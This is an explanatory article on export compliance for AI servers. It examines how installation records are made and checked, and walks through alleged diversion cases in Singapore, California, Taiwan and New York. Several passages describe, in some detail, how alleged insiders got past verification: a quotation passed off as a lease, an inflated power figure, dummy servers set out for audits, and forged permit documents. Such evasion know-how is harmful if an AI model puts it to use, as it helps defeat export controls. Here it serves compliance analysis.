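# Insider collusion and falsified installation records in AI hardware export compliance

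## What an installation record has to prove, and who writes it

Export compliance for AI hardware means ensuring that computers built around advanced AI chips reach only the buyers and countries that the law allows. The usual unit of trade is the AI server, a computer that typically holds eight such chips and that its maker sells and tracks as one machine. The seller rarely sees a server again once it has left for another country, so it relies on installation records, which are documents, photographs, logs and reports that someone offers as proof that the server is installed or in use at a stated place. In 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan and New York alleged that employees of Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, and of Supermicro, an American maker of AI servers, or people close to those employees, helped traders falsify such records while the machines went to China. The Supermicro co-founder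 charged in New York has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

### The export rule in December 2026

Washington banned exports of high-end Nvidia chips to China in 2022 over concern about military use, according to Reuters' *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud*. The same chip can train a commercial chatbot or run simulations for a weapons laboratory, and inspecting it does not show which, so the control depends on who receives the chip and where it goes. A seller needs a licence. This requirement rests on a formal finding that moving this much computing power to China poses an unacceptable risk to national security, which prosecutors summarise in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

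The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes these rules, changed the terms twice in 2026. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for direct sales with case-by-case review for chips that have a total processing performance (TPP, the regulations' score for computing speed) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips fall within these limits. Stronger chips still face a presumption of denial, and the administration never agreed to sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

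An applicant must certify, among other things, that US orders will not be delayed, that shipments to China will stay within half of the product's US volume, and that the recipient screens its own customers. An independent US laboratory with no financial interest in the deal must also test the chips, though it may work from samples. These tests confirm what the chip is, but assurance about where it goes afterwards comes from the applicant's certificate and the recipient's own procedures. The bureau promises to routinely confirm the relevant parts. Only exports from the United States qualify for the easier review. Re-exports to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, so the January rule did not open a lawful route through Southeast Asia.

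Officials approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, according to House committee records in Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Nvidia booked $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China in the quarter ending in October, then stopped shipping, even for orders Washington had cleared. Its interim chief executive gave no reason, though Beijing had by then restricted H200 imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. H200 licences are therefore legally available in December 2026, but Nvidia is not using them.

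The second change took effect on 19 November and matters more for installation records. It requires a licence for advanced chips and servers going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The bureau believes chips leak through all five to countries such as China, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Recipients with an American parent company are exempt, so somebody also has to establish who the buyer's parent really is. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that exporters relying on this exemption must report to the bureau monthly.

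Under the November rule, a supplier also needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is roughly 570 chips at the January ceiling, or about 70 servers. If the data centre will not give adequate information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that chips already in place can need fresh authorisation when their use changes.

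Before 19 November a seller could generally ship an advanced server to a genuine Malaysian buyer without a licence, but not to the same buyer acting for a Chinese company. The two sales could look identical at the loading dock. What separated them was a declaration about the end user, the organisation that would actually operate the machine, and no licensing officer had to read that declaration before the server left. Large imports into the region did not settle the matter either way: The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes data centres there renting computing time to Chinese companies, a business that appeared lawful at the time. (The bureau now maintains that its older rule already covered some of it.)

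### One server, from designer to data centre

Nvidia designs the H200 chip, and TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan. Suppose a server assembler, such as Supermicro, Dell or Asus, builds eight of these chips into a server and gives the server a serial number. The assembler may sell it directly to the real user or through an intermediary, meaning a distributor, trading company or broker. Even in the licensed China trade, approved Chinese customers could buy H200s from Nvidia or through distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026).

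The declared buyer then signs an end-user statement, saying who will use the servers, where and for what, and promising not to re-export them. Many buyers rent space, power and a network connection in another company's data centre (colocation), so the servers can end up on premises whose operator has no contract with the assembler, let alone with Nvidia.

A billing address is poor evidence of where a server is. In the third quarter of one year, Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's billings, yet a minister told Parliament in February 2025 that goods physically delivered there made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, as The Straits Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* reports. This gap is not suspicious by itself, since companies often buy through regional offices. A shipping address can be nearly as poor as evidence because of transshipment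 (sending goods through a third country on the way to their final destination).

### Four claims and the records behind them

When a seller calls a customer "verified", the word can cover four separate claims.

An installation record has to prove that the buyer exists, does the business it describes, and is buying for its own use. It also has to prove that the named data centre exists, that the buyer has a right to space in it, and that it has enough power and cooling for the number of servers on order. Finally, it has to prove that these particular servers, identified by serial number, reached that building, and that they are still there and being used by the declared end user.

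Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. A real company with real revenue can resell the servers it buys, a well-equipped data centre can stand half empty because the servers never came, and servers that were all delivered on Monday can be gone by Friday. A seller can investigate the buyer and the site before shipping anything. Arrival concerns a single date, but compliance ultimately depends on the servers staying in place, and any check of that starts to go out of date the next day. Since November, the claim of continued presence has also had to cover how the servers are used, because an owner who never moves a server can still breach the rule by renting enough of its computing time to a Chinese company.

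The table lists the usual records. An independent check here means one that reaches its source without going through the buyer or the salesperson who wants the order.

| Record | Claim it supports | Who writes it | Who relies on it | Who could check it independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-user statement | The buyer is genuine | The declared buyer, sometimes with a distributor's help | The assembler's compliance staff; licensing officials | An investigator using company registers, accounts and bank references |
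| Lease or colocation contract | The site can run the machines | The data-centre operator and the buyer | The assembler's compliance staff | The operator's head office, if the checker finds the contact details itself |
| Site inspection report (from a visit before the sale) | The site can run the machines | An employee or agent of the seller | Compliance staff who approve the order | A second inspector with no stake in the sale |
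| Delivery receipt | The machines arrived | The carrier, with a signature from whoever takes the crates | The assembler's shipping and finance staff | Customs; the carrier's own tracking system |
| Serial-number list | The machines arrived | The assembler at dispatch; the buyer or an auditor at the site | Auditors and repair staff | An auditor who reads the numbers from the running machines |
| Photographs | The machines arrived, or are still there | Whoever holds the camera, often the buyer | Compliance staff in another country | A visitor who comes without warning |
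| Usage log | The machines are still there and in use | The buyer or the data-centre operator | The seller's auditors; licensing officials | The landlord's power and network records; the chip designer, where the chip can answer it directly |

The buyer writes, signs or supplies much of the installation record, and a dishonest buyer has the most to gain from a false entry. Even accurate documents often prove less than readers assume. A signed delivery receipt is evidence only that someone accepted crates, and a photograph of a serial-number label doesn't prove that the machine is there. The assembler's list of serial numbers identifies the machines that left the factory, but it doesn't show where they went until someone reads the same numbers at the installation site, and even then it confirms their location only for that day. A chip registry, which records each controlled chip's owner and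 location and is updated by the holders at every transfer, would extend the list past the first sale.

Unlike the buyer's documents, the inspection report and the assembler's own serial-number list come from the seller's side. So does a post-delivery audit, in which the seller or its auditor visits to see whether the servers are where the records place them. Governments can do an end-use check, an official inspection at the declared user's premises. All of these help verify the buyer's documents, but only if the people responsible for them are honest.

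### Outside fraud and insider collusion

Insider collusion occurs when an employee or agent who takes part in a check knowingly helps the people it is meant to catch. The insider might inspect the site, arrange the auditor's visit or approve the file. A tired reviewer who fails to notice a forged lease has made a mistake but has not colluded. A buyer's finance director who lies to the seller without an insider's help is not colluding in this sense either, because she has no part in the seller's check. The insider may also deceive his own employer, as New York prosecutors allege happened to Supermicro's compliance team.

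Outsiders who commit fraud without an insider's help have to deceive people who don't want to help them. The public charges in Singapore describe this kind of fraud. Prosecutors charged three men, Aaron Woon, Alan Wei and Li Ming, in February 2025. CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips* reports that new charges against Woon and Wei a week later named Dell and Supermicro as the suppliers and alleged a false promise that the servers would go only to authorised users. By July 2026 the case also covered Asus, purchases from November 2023 to February 2025, and a fourth defendant, Jenny Lim. Wei, Woon and Lim, senior officers of a group of companies called Aperia, allegedly told the suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user. Li allegedly posed as an employee of another firm, Luxuriate Your Life, which he said would keep its servers and lease them out,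 according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*.

On 12 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. He held senior posts at two companies that bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, for more than $100 million, according to Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. If the charges are right, Aperia, the supposed end user, was reselling an average of about 22 servers per transaction. The authorities do not claim that all the servers contained Nvidia chips.

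The five defendants are all on the buying side, and none of the reported charges is against a supplier's employee. The charges concern what the accused told the sellers, so prosecutors need not show that anything reached China. The home affairs minister said in March 2025 that he did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. He also said that the investigation began with an anonymous tip, so it is unclear whether any supplier's own checks had raised doubts. Lawyers for Wei and the three Aperia companies said in July that their clients will contest every charge, according to a later article in The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* coverage. Shi, who is cooperating according to his lawyer, is due back in court on 4 January 2027.

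The US case against Greg Lui depends on where servers ended up. Federal agents arrested Lui, who owns the California reseller Earthmade Computer, on 1 October 2026, and the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges of export conspiracy, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he and others gave manufacturers false documents naming acceptable users, then sent the servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The alleged source of payment is also unusual for data-centre computers. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Earthmade received more than $176 million in ten months from two Malaysian shipping companies.

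A reseller can be either an outsider or an insider. If a manufacturer had relied on Lui to vet customers on its behalf, he would have been an insider, but press accounts of the indictment describe him only as giving it false documents. Prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail. Coverage from early October does not mention a plea or name a lawyer for him, and the Los Angeles Times could not reach him for comment (*California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026).

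One order in the indictment shows why a record of arrival doesn't prove that hardware stayed. Lui allegedly bought 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips for about $7.6 million, and a packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. That list may have been accurate. But prosecutors say that soon afterwards one of his associates wrote to a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. If they had, an honest auditor who later went to Kuala Lumpur to check the serial numbers would have found none of the servers there.

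## Checking the buyer and the site before the sale

On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung charged eight people over an order for 130 Supermicro servers built around Nvidia's B300 chip. The buyer had declared that it would run the servers itself, in a rented room at a Taiwanese data centre. Prosecutors say that 74 of the servers went to China and that customs officers held back the other 56. The accused include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary, who allegedly helped the order get past their own employers' checks. Prosecutors have accused neither company of wrongdoing.

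Some reports count nine defendants because, according to Taipei Times, eight people face charges over the exports and a ninth faces charges in a related case about money allegedly siphoned from a distributor. The owner of the buying company is on the run, and prosecutors had not indicted him when Focus Taiwan published *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026).

### What a buyer had to pass

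UDN's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*, a Taiwanese newspaper report on the indictment, gives the fullest description of the procedure. To buy these servers from Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary, a company first had to get onto Nvidia's whitelist of vetted buyers. It then had to supply an end-user statement and documents on the intended use. The Taiwan offices and parent companies of both Nvidia and Supermicro had to complete their reviews before the sale could go ahead. The buyer could not resell the servers. The subsidiary also checked the source of the buyer's money. For a large order, sales and technical staff from Nvidia and Supermicro had to inspect the site together.

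Reports differ slightly on what counts as a large order, though an order for 130 servers is large by either definition. Focus Taiwan and Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) put the threshold at more than eight servers, while UDN and The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* put it at eight or more. The Chinese phrase in UDN's report usually includes the number itself, so the difference probably arose in translation.

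UDN describes all of this as the two companies' internal policy, which helps explain why prosecutors charged breach of trust and forgery. These checks all come before delivery, so they cannot show that the servers arrived at the site or stayed there.

Including sales staff in an inspection makes sense because they know the customer and can arrange access. But they may also earn a bonus if the order goes through. Prosecutors say both of the accused Supermicro managers in this case earned such bonuses.

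### The order, check by check

The buyer was Flying Tiger Technology, a server seller. In February 2025 its owner and its president, both surnamed Chen, allegedly worked with people prosecutors have not identified to take control of a company in Japan that could serve as a transit point. Flying Tiger also got onto Nvidia's whitelist through what the indictment calls "unidentified means", according to The Business Times. Prosecutors have not named anyone responsible for getting it onto the list, and possibly nobody inside Nvidia helped.

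Even so, a reviewer had reason to ask why a firm that trades in servers was presenting itself as the final user of 130 of them, or 1,040 chips at eight to a server. The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) puts the price of a B300 server in China at around $1 million, close to double the American price, which would make this order worth more than $65 million at American prices. Server traders can start running data centres, but a company that has done so should be able to show engineers on its payroll and customers waiting for computing time.

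From July 2025, having found a prospective customer, the two Chens allegedly planned the purchase with three people at other companies, including Lin, a senior sales manager at Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary. Prosecutors say Lin explained how the review worked so that Flying Tiger could prepare its papers in advance. They also say he approached Chang, a senior partner manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, to apply for an allocation of servers. Much of this would look like ordinary sales work to a colleague, since sales managers routinely explain forms to customers. It becomes collusion only if Lin knew, as prosecutors allege, that the customer intended to resell.

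The check on funds allegedly failed because of Lu, the general manager of Albatron Technology, a Taiwan-listed Supermicro distributor. Lu arranged for Flying Tiger to buy through Albatron with money Albatron advanced, so Supermicro dealt with a paying customer it already knew. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, citing the trade newspaper Digitimes, reports that this kept Supermicro from examining the source of Flying Tiger's money. Lu has admitted the charges, according to UDN.

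Prosecutors also say that Flying Tiger lacked the funds for the purchase and that the payment came from a Chinese company. Press accounts do not explain how this fits with Albatron's advance. Albatron may have paid Supermicro first and then recovered the money from sales to China. If so, a bank reference for Albatron would have been genuine but of little use. A reviewer would have learned more by asking Albatron who would repay it and when.

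On 8 September 2025 Flying Tiger's president completed Supermicro's end-user statement. He named his own company as the end user and said the servers would be installed in Taiwan, in a room rented from Chief Telecom, a Taiwanese data-centre operator. He also declared that Flying Tiger would not export the servers to anyone under US sanctions and acknowledged that it had to follow US export rules. UDN reports that prosecutors consider these declarations false. At this step the buyer himself allegedly did the deceiving, and the insiders contributed by not challenging his statement.

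Two days later, Chang and Lin went to Chief Telecom for the joint inspection with Lu and Flying Tiger's owner, and with colleagues from both companies' Taiwan offices who, prosecutors say, knew nothing of the plan. (UDN also lists the head of Long Wins, a trading company, whose main role came months later.) Tsai, the Chief Telecom project manager who handled the account, had allegedly made Flying Tiger's rented room look operational. The inspection did not require dummy servers, non-working replicas that can stand in for missing machines, because none of the 130 servers was due to be there yet.

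The visitors also had a document to consider, allegedly a price quotation from Chief Telecom that Flying Tiger used in place of a lease. A quotation shows only that a landlord offered a certain amount of space and power at a certain price, whereas a lease shows that the tenant has agreed to pay for it. A careful reader can usually tell them apart by looking for the tenant's signature and a start date. Prosecutors say Chang knew what the document was and kept quiet, and that he also concealed that the rented area could not support 130 servers. The Nvidia colleagues who did not know this believed the site met the rules.

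In the last step, Chang reported to headquarters. He emailed senior people at Nvidia to say that the verification was complete and to ask them to approve the order, according to *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, Central News Agency, 2026). *涉嫌非法轉賣高階伺服器至大陸案...是方經理今出庭 否認犯罪* (UDN) reports that he sent this request before the review had finished. Supermicro then agreed to sell all 130 servers.

Chang's email served as the installation record for the executives who received it. They had not seen the room, and his statement that somebody had checked it gave them no way to notice the missing lease. If the rules had required Chang to attach the signed contract and the power figure, an approver abroad could have compared the figure with the order in a minute or two.

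### The power test

Electrical power offers a simple test of whether a site can run an order. The checker takes the rated power of one server from the assembler's data sheet for that exact model, multiplies it by the number of servers, and compares the result with the power that the buyer has under contract:

**number of servers × rated power per server ≤ contracted power**

Almost all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so the room needs about as many kilowatts of cooling as its servers draw.

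Prosecutors say that Chief Telecom's room had too little electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers, but press accounts of their statement give no kilowatt figures. SETN's *盜賣晶片藏鏡人／真機房一招騙稽查 排線燈號會亮連專家也中招* (2026), a reprint from the magazine Mirror Weekly, reports that Chief Telecom's quotation originally estimated 100 kilowatts, that Lin changed this to 1.3 megawatts, and that the altered version then went to Chang. These figures need some caution because the magazine also says the second batch of servers arrived in March, weeks after the dates UDN gives for their departure from Taiwan.

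The altered figure, 1.3 megawatts, is exactly 130 times 10 kilowatts. If the magazine is right, whoever changed the quotation had worked out what the power test required and written in the figure a reviewer would want to see.

At 10 kilowatts per server, a room with 100 kilowatts can run ten servers, so the order for 130 was 13 times too large. The result does not depend much on the exact rating. At 15 kilowatts per server, the order would need 1.95 megawatts, and the room could run six. For all 130 to fit within 100 kilowatts, each would have to draw less than 770 watts, which is less than many electric kettles use. Each of a server's eight chips would then get under 100 watts, even if the fans and memory used no power.

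The comparison has to use the power the buyer has rented. Chief Telecom runs a real data centre, so a visitor sees working equipment and heavy power cables, nearly all of which serve other tenants. This may be why the visit reassured the colleagues who did not know of the plan.

When asked about earlier sales it had approved to companies that allegedly lacked the data-centre space, Nvidia replied that "a startup's growth plan in a friendly nation is an opportunity for America", according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. This argument against applying the test strictly has some merit. Companies order servers months ahead and may rent more power while they wait, so a test on the day of the order would turn away some honest buyers. But the same article says that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, had repeatedly said that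 the company gives priority to customers who can use its products immediately.

Staged delivery offers a way round this difficulty, because the seller can apply the test at each stage to everything delivered so far. Supermicro delivered in three stages, of 2, 64 and 64 servers. At 10 kilowatts each, the first two servers need 20 kilowatts, which the room could supply. The second stage raises the total to 66 servers and 660 kilowatts, more than six times the original quotation. A seller who held each stage until the contracted power had caught up could still have supplied a growing company, and in this case would have held back 128 servers. According to Focus Taiwan, the two Chens allegedly gave Supermicro's subsidiary another false statement at the second stage and received the 64 servers.

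Even this version of the test needs an accurate figure for the contracted power. Tsai was Chief Telecom's representative on the account, so an inspector who asked the data centre for the figure would have been dealing with Tsai. The inspector would have to get it from someone else at Chief Telecom, such as the billing department, using independently found contact details. Even with an accurate figure, a buyer willing to pay rent on 1.3 megawatts could pass the test and still send the servers abroad, though this would cost more and leave a large, empty room that the buyer would have to explain.

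### Where the 130 servers went

The customer Flying Tiger had lined up could not pay. By then the first two servers had arrived, and UDN's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴* reports that Flying Tiger feared losing its place on the whitelist if it did not complete the purchase. Lu allegedly introduced a replacement buyer in China, which UDN's reports call customer A.

Customer B came in by a different route. Long Wins, the trading company, had a Chinese client who wanted servers. Its head, surnamed Wang, asked a friend, also surnamed Wang, who was a senior sales manager at Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary. Supermicro's Wang searched the company's internal system and found that Albatron had stock. According to UDN, he worked out from this that Lin was selling to China and used this to demand a share of the servers for his own side to sell. Lin agreed, to keep the matter quiet.

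If this account is right, a Supermicro employee could tell from an ordinary stock query that something was wrong with the order. The system listed the servers as available from a distributor when they were supposed to be on their way to a room at Chief Telecom. Supermicro's compliance staff presumably had access to the same information and could have compared it with the end-user statement if anyone had asked them to.

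Prosecutors' figures, as UDN gives them, account for every server:

| Exported in 2026 | Servers | Delivery stage | Route | Chinese customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 16 | First and second | Direct to China | A |
| 30 January | 26 | First and second | Through Indonesia | B |
| 2 and 12 February | 24 | First and second | Through Indonesia | A |
| 11 April (date of leaving Japan) | 8 | Third | Through Japan and Hong Kong | B |
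| Never left Taiwan | 56 | Third | Declared for Japan | A (intended) |

Customer A therefore received 40 servers and customer B 34, which matches The Business Times' reading of the indictment. The date of the later February shipment is in doubt because UDN's second account gives the 24th instead of the 12th. UDN may have confused the date with the number of servers.

Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, which closely follows the prosecutors' press release, says Supermicro made its deliveries in January and March 2026. If those dates are right, the first 66 servers had all left Taiwan within eight weeks of arriving, even if they arrived on 1 January, the earliest possible date. The only inspection that UDN and The Business Times describe took place almost four months before that date.

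### How the scheme came to light

The last 56 servers were also meant to go through Japan. Yu, who ran a customs-clearance business and handled the exports, declared them for shipment to the Japanese company. Officers of Taiwan's Customs Administration noticed something irregular and told him to obtain a government export permit for strategic high-tech goods. Yu allegedly made up supporting documents by pasting together pages from Supermicro's website and submitted them with the application. The affair came to light before the trade authority issued a permit, and the servers stayed in Taiwan.

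According to UDN's second account, this forgery exposed the whole scheme. UDN's *走私高階伺服器轉賣大陸案開庭 輝達經理喊冤：有一定程序非我說了算* instead reports that coast guard investigators came across the server exports by accident while looking into drug smuggling. Both may be true, since the smuggling inquiry could have led investigators to Yu while customs officers were questioning his paperwork. The reports do not establish which came first.

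In either version, officials who had no part in the sale made the discovery. The customs officers did not need to know about the whitelist or the September inspection. They asked for a document that Lin and Chang could not provide, and Yu had to forge it for readers whom nobody in the group could influence. Tom's Hardware notes that prosecutors uncovered this sales channel before any Supermicro audit did. Supermicro told the Associated Press that its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities led to the arrests of two of its former employees.

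Investigators then worked back up the supply chain. On 20 May they searched 12 homes and offices and detained Yu, Wang of Long Wins and Flying Tiger's president, according to 林 (2026), in *狂撈5.6億！搭載輝達高階晶片AI伺服器偷賣中國 3人收押禁見*. On 29 June they searched Albatron, Chief Telecom and Supermicro's subsidiary. The Business Times' *Nvidia employee detained by Taiwan in China chip smuggling probe* reports that investigators searched Chang's home and his desk at Nvidia's Taipei office on 24 July, and that a court ordered his detention. It had taken investigators two months to get from the man who filled in the export forms to Chang, who had reported the inspection complete.

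A few days after the seizure in May, Huang said in Taipei that Nvidia was "rigorous" in explaining the rules and that Supermicro needed to do better. Supermicro answered that its policies matched those of companies such as Nvidia and called for industry-wide solutions. But Nvidia had vetted the buyer, and its own staff had been in the room at Chief Telecom. Nvidia has since removed more than half of its Asian customers from the whitelist, according to The Next Web. A shorter list is easier to monitor, but the value of the change is hard to judge because nobody has explained how Flying Tiger got onto the original list.

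### Who gained

Prosecutors say the two Chens received US$21,205,531 in proceeds from the 74 servers. Lianhe Zaobao reports that this is what remained after the cost of the goods, so the resale brought in about US$287,000 per server above that cost.

The alleged insiders earned far less. UDN reports that Lin received a sales bonus of more than NT$1 million and that Supermicro's Wang received one of more than NT$2 million. Lianhe Zaobao puts the bonuses at about US$63,000 and US$84,000, or roughly NT$2.0 million and NT$2.7 million at the exchange rate implied by the Central News Agency's report. The two accounts are therefore consistent for Wang, and for Lin if his bonus was just under NT$2 million. Lu expected NT$6 million from Albatron and had received a little over NT$160,000.

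These were bonuses for completing an order, which an honest sale would also have earned. An employer checking the two managers' pay for bribes would have found only bonuses from its own incentive scheme. Separately, Lin allegedly let Wang's side take a share of the proceeds, but press accounts do not give the amount.

The related case does involve disguised payments, and it also produced false installation records. A businessman surnamed Ho, a friend of Lin's, allegedly issued four invoices to Albatron for work that his company never did. Tom's Hardware describes the work as installation. Albatron paid out about NT$39 million this way, and prosecutors charged Ho, Lin and Lu with aggravated breach of trust. Prosecutors say the purpose was to take money out of Albatron. But an auditor who later checked Albatron's books for evidence that someone had installed the servers would have found four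 invoices that appeared to prove it.

### What the Nvidia manager knew

Chang denies the charges. At the first preparatory hearing, on 16 October 2026, he told the Keelung District Court that prosecutors had misunderstood his job. He said that the process had set procedures and that many of the decisions were not his alone.

Nvidia has defended Chang. In November it told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, that it had investigated thoroughly and "found no indication that our employee knew of the alleged diversion effort". Its representatives had also told Taiwanese political officials that they disagreed with the charges and believed he should not be under investigation, according to people familiar with the matter. The officials replied that they had no role in the proceedings. Prosecutors said they knew of no such approach and repeated that Chang was the core figure in releasing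 the servers. World Journal's *Nvidia員工涉轉賣高階伺服器 基檢：無官員關切* reports that they also said no official had tried to influence the investigation.

Nvidia's statement addresses only part of the prosecutors' case. The company says that Chang did not know the servers would be diverted. Prosecutors also accuse him of knowing that a quotation was standing in for a lease, hiding the room's lack of capacity, and asking for approval before the review was complete. A manager in a hurry to close a large deal could do all three without knowing that the servers would leave Taiwan. He would then have falsified a check without colluding in the diversion.

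The order of events gives this defence some support. UDN reports that the Chinese customers appeared only after the first two servers had arrived, months after the inspection, and that the original customer was an unidentified man of unreported nationality. There may have been no Chinese sale for Chang to know about in September 2025. Press accounts of the indictment also mention no bonus or other payment to him, whereas they do mention such payments to the two Supermicro managers.

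The prosecutors' most damaging allegation is that Chang deliberately concealed both Flying Tiger's lack of funds and the Chinese origin of the payment. If they can show that he knew a Chinese company was paying for servers declared for use in Taiwan, it will be hard to believe he saw nothing wrong with the destination. Much depends on when he learned the source of the money, which is not in the public reports.

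Prosecutors have asked for the maximum of five years in prison for Chang, Lin and the two Wangs. They want three years for Tsai and for Flying Tiger's president, 18 months for Yu, and leniency for Lu, who cooperated. At the second preparatory hearing, on 16 November, the judge was still establishing which points the two sides dispute.

Tsai appeared at that hearing and denied any crime. He compared Chief Telecom to a landlord and said that customers in the industry commonly move their servers. He said that Flying Tiger's people had told him the servers would be sold to Japan, and that he began to suspect China only after the Lunar New Year of 2026, when he heard someone mention how much a server would sell for there. This account may help him on the question of China, but it is hard to reconcile with an end-user statement that named Taiwan as the place of installation and with sale terms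 that prohibited resale. Whether he knew the statement was false when he received the inspectors depends on when Flying Tiger's people told him about Japan, and UDN's report does not give that date.

His employer, Chief Telecom, had already described its own role in a similar way. The day after the June search, it said that it only provides data-centre space and has no right to interfere with customers' equipment, according to DIGITIMES's *是方捲入AI伺服器走私案疑雲 澄清與客戶行為無涉、營運一切正常* (2026). UDN's *涉嫌出口AI伺服器至中港澳* reports that the company also promised an internal and external inquiry and severe punishment for any employee who had broken the law. If customers can remove their servers whenever they like, even a genuine lease gives the seller no warning that the servers are leaving.

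## Checking the servers after delivery

Someone has to visit the site to confirm that servers are still where the seller delivered them. The visit can be the seller's own post-delivery audit or a government's end-use check, which the US Commerce Department calls a post-shipment verification when it follows an export. Prosecutors in New York say that a Southeast Asian company that had bought servers from Supermicro underwent one of each, in August and December 2025. They say that both times, people working with the buyer had set out dummy servers, and the real ones had already gone to China.

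### What an inspector can see

The two kinds of visit look much the same inside the building. The inspector brings a list of serial numbers, ideally from the assembler's dispatch records, counts the machines, checks the labels on the boxes and cases against the list, and takes photographs. Some inspectors also open a case or question the buyer's staff.

| Observation | What it proves | What can still be wrong |
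|---|---|---|
| Count | The building holds that many objects of the right shape | Some may be replicas, or another owner's servers on loan for the day |
| Label on the box | Somebody put the assembler's label there | The box may hold something else |
| Serial number on the case | The sticker carries a number from this order | The sticker may have come off another machine, or be a copy |
| Photograph or video | The camera saw this scene at some point | The place and date may be false, and the machines may not work |
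| A look inside the case | The parts are there | The parts may be dead, or belong to a different order |
| Interview | The buyer has committed to an account | The account may be a lie |

Counting the servers can catch a careless fraud, in which they have been removed and not replaced. Checking serial numbers makes substitution harder, because a buyer cannot simply borrow other servers for the inspection.

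The count, the label, the sticker and the photograph all depend on the outside of the machine. One good replica with the right sticker passes all four checks, so an inspector who relies on them may be more confident than the evidence justifies. To read the number stored inside a server, an inspector has to switch it on, which is impossible while it is in a sealed carton.

Government inspectors can bring law enforcement officers and a supplier's sales records, which a private auditor lacks. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* describes an end-use check at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation over suspected chip diversion. In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security visited the company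 with Singapore law enforcement officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. If Nvidia had answered by then, the agents could compare what they saw with sales records that did not come from Megaspeed. The official statement on the investigation announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang.

An interview can also be useful when the inspector doesn't detect a lie. Lying to a federal officer can be a crime, so the buyer's staff take a legal risk by answering falsely, and investigators can revisit their answers later.

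### The New York indictment

On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men who worked for or with Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, 71, co-founded the company in 1993 and was a director and its senior vice president of business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, worked in its Taiwan office. Prosecutors call him a general manager, but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) calls him a sales manager. He is not involved in the Keelung case, in which an Nvidia manager also named Chang is on trial. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44, was an outside contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer".

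Liaw had already resigned all his positions at Supermicro in 2018 after an internal audit committee investigation, but he returned as an adviser in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*. The Indian Express, citing the indictment, reports that the alleged scheme began around October 2023, about two months before he rejoined the board. Prosecutors say the purpose was to drive sales. Liaw owned 2.6 per cent of Supermicro, so higher sales could benefit him as a shareholder even without side payments.

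The main public account is *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a statement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. It alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to order servers as if for the company's own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1 allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

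Everything on this route could have looked normal until Company-1 took delivery, and the delivery receipts could have been accurate.

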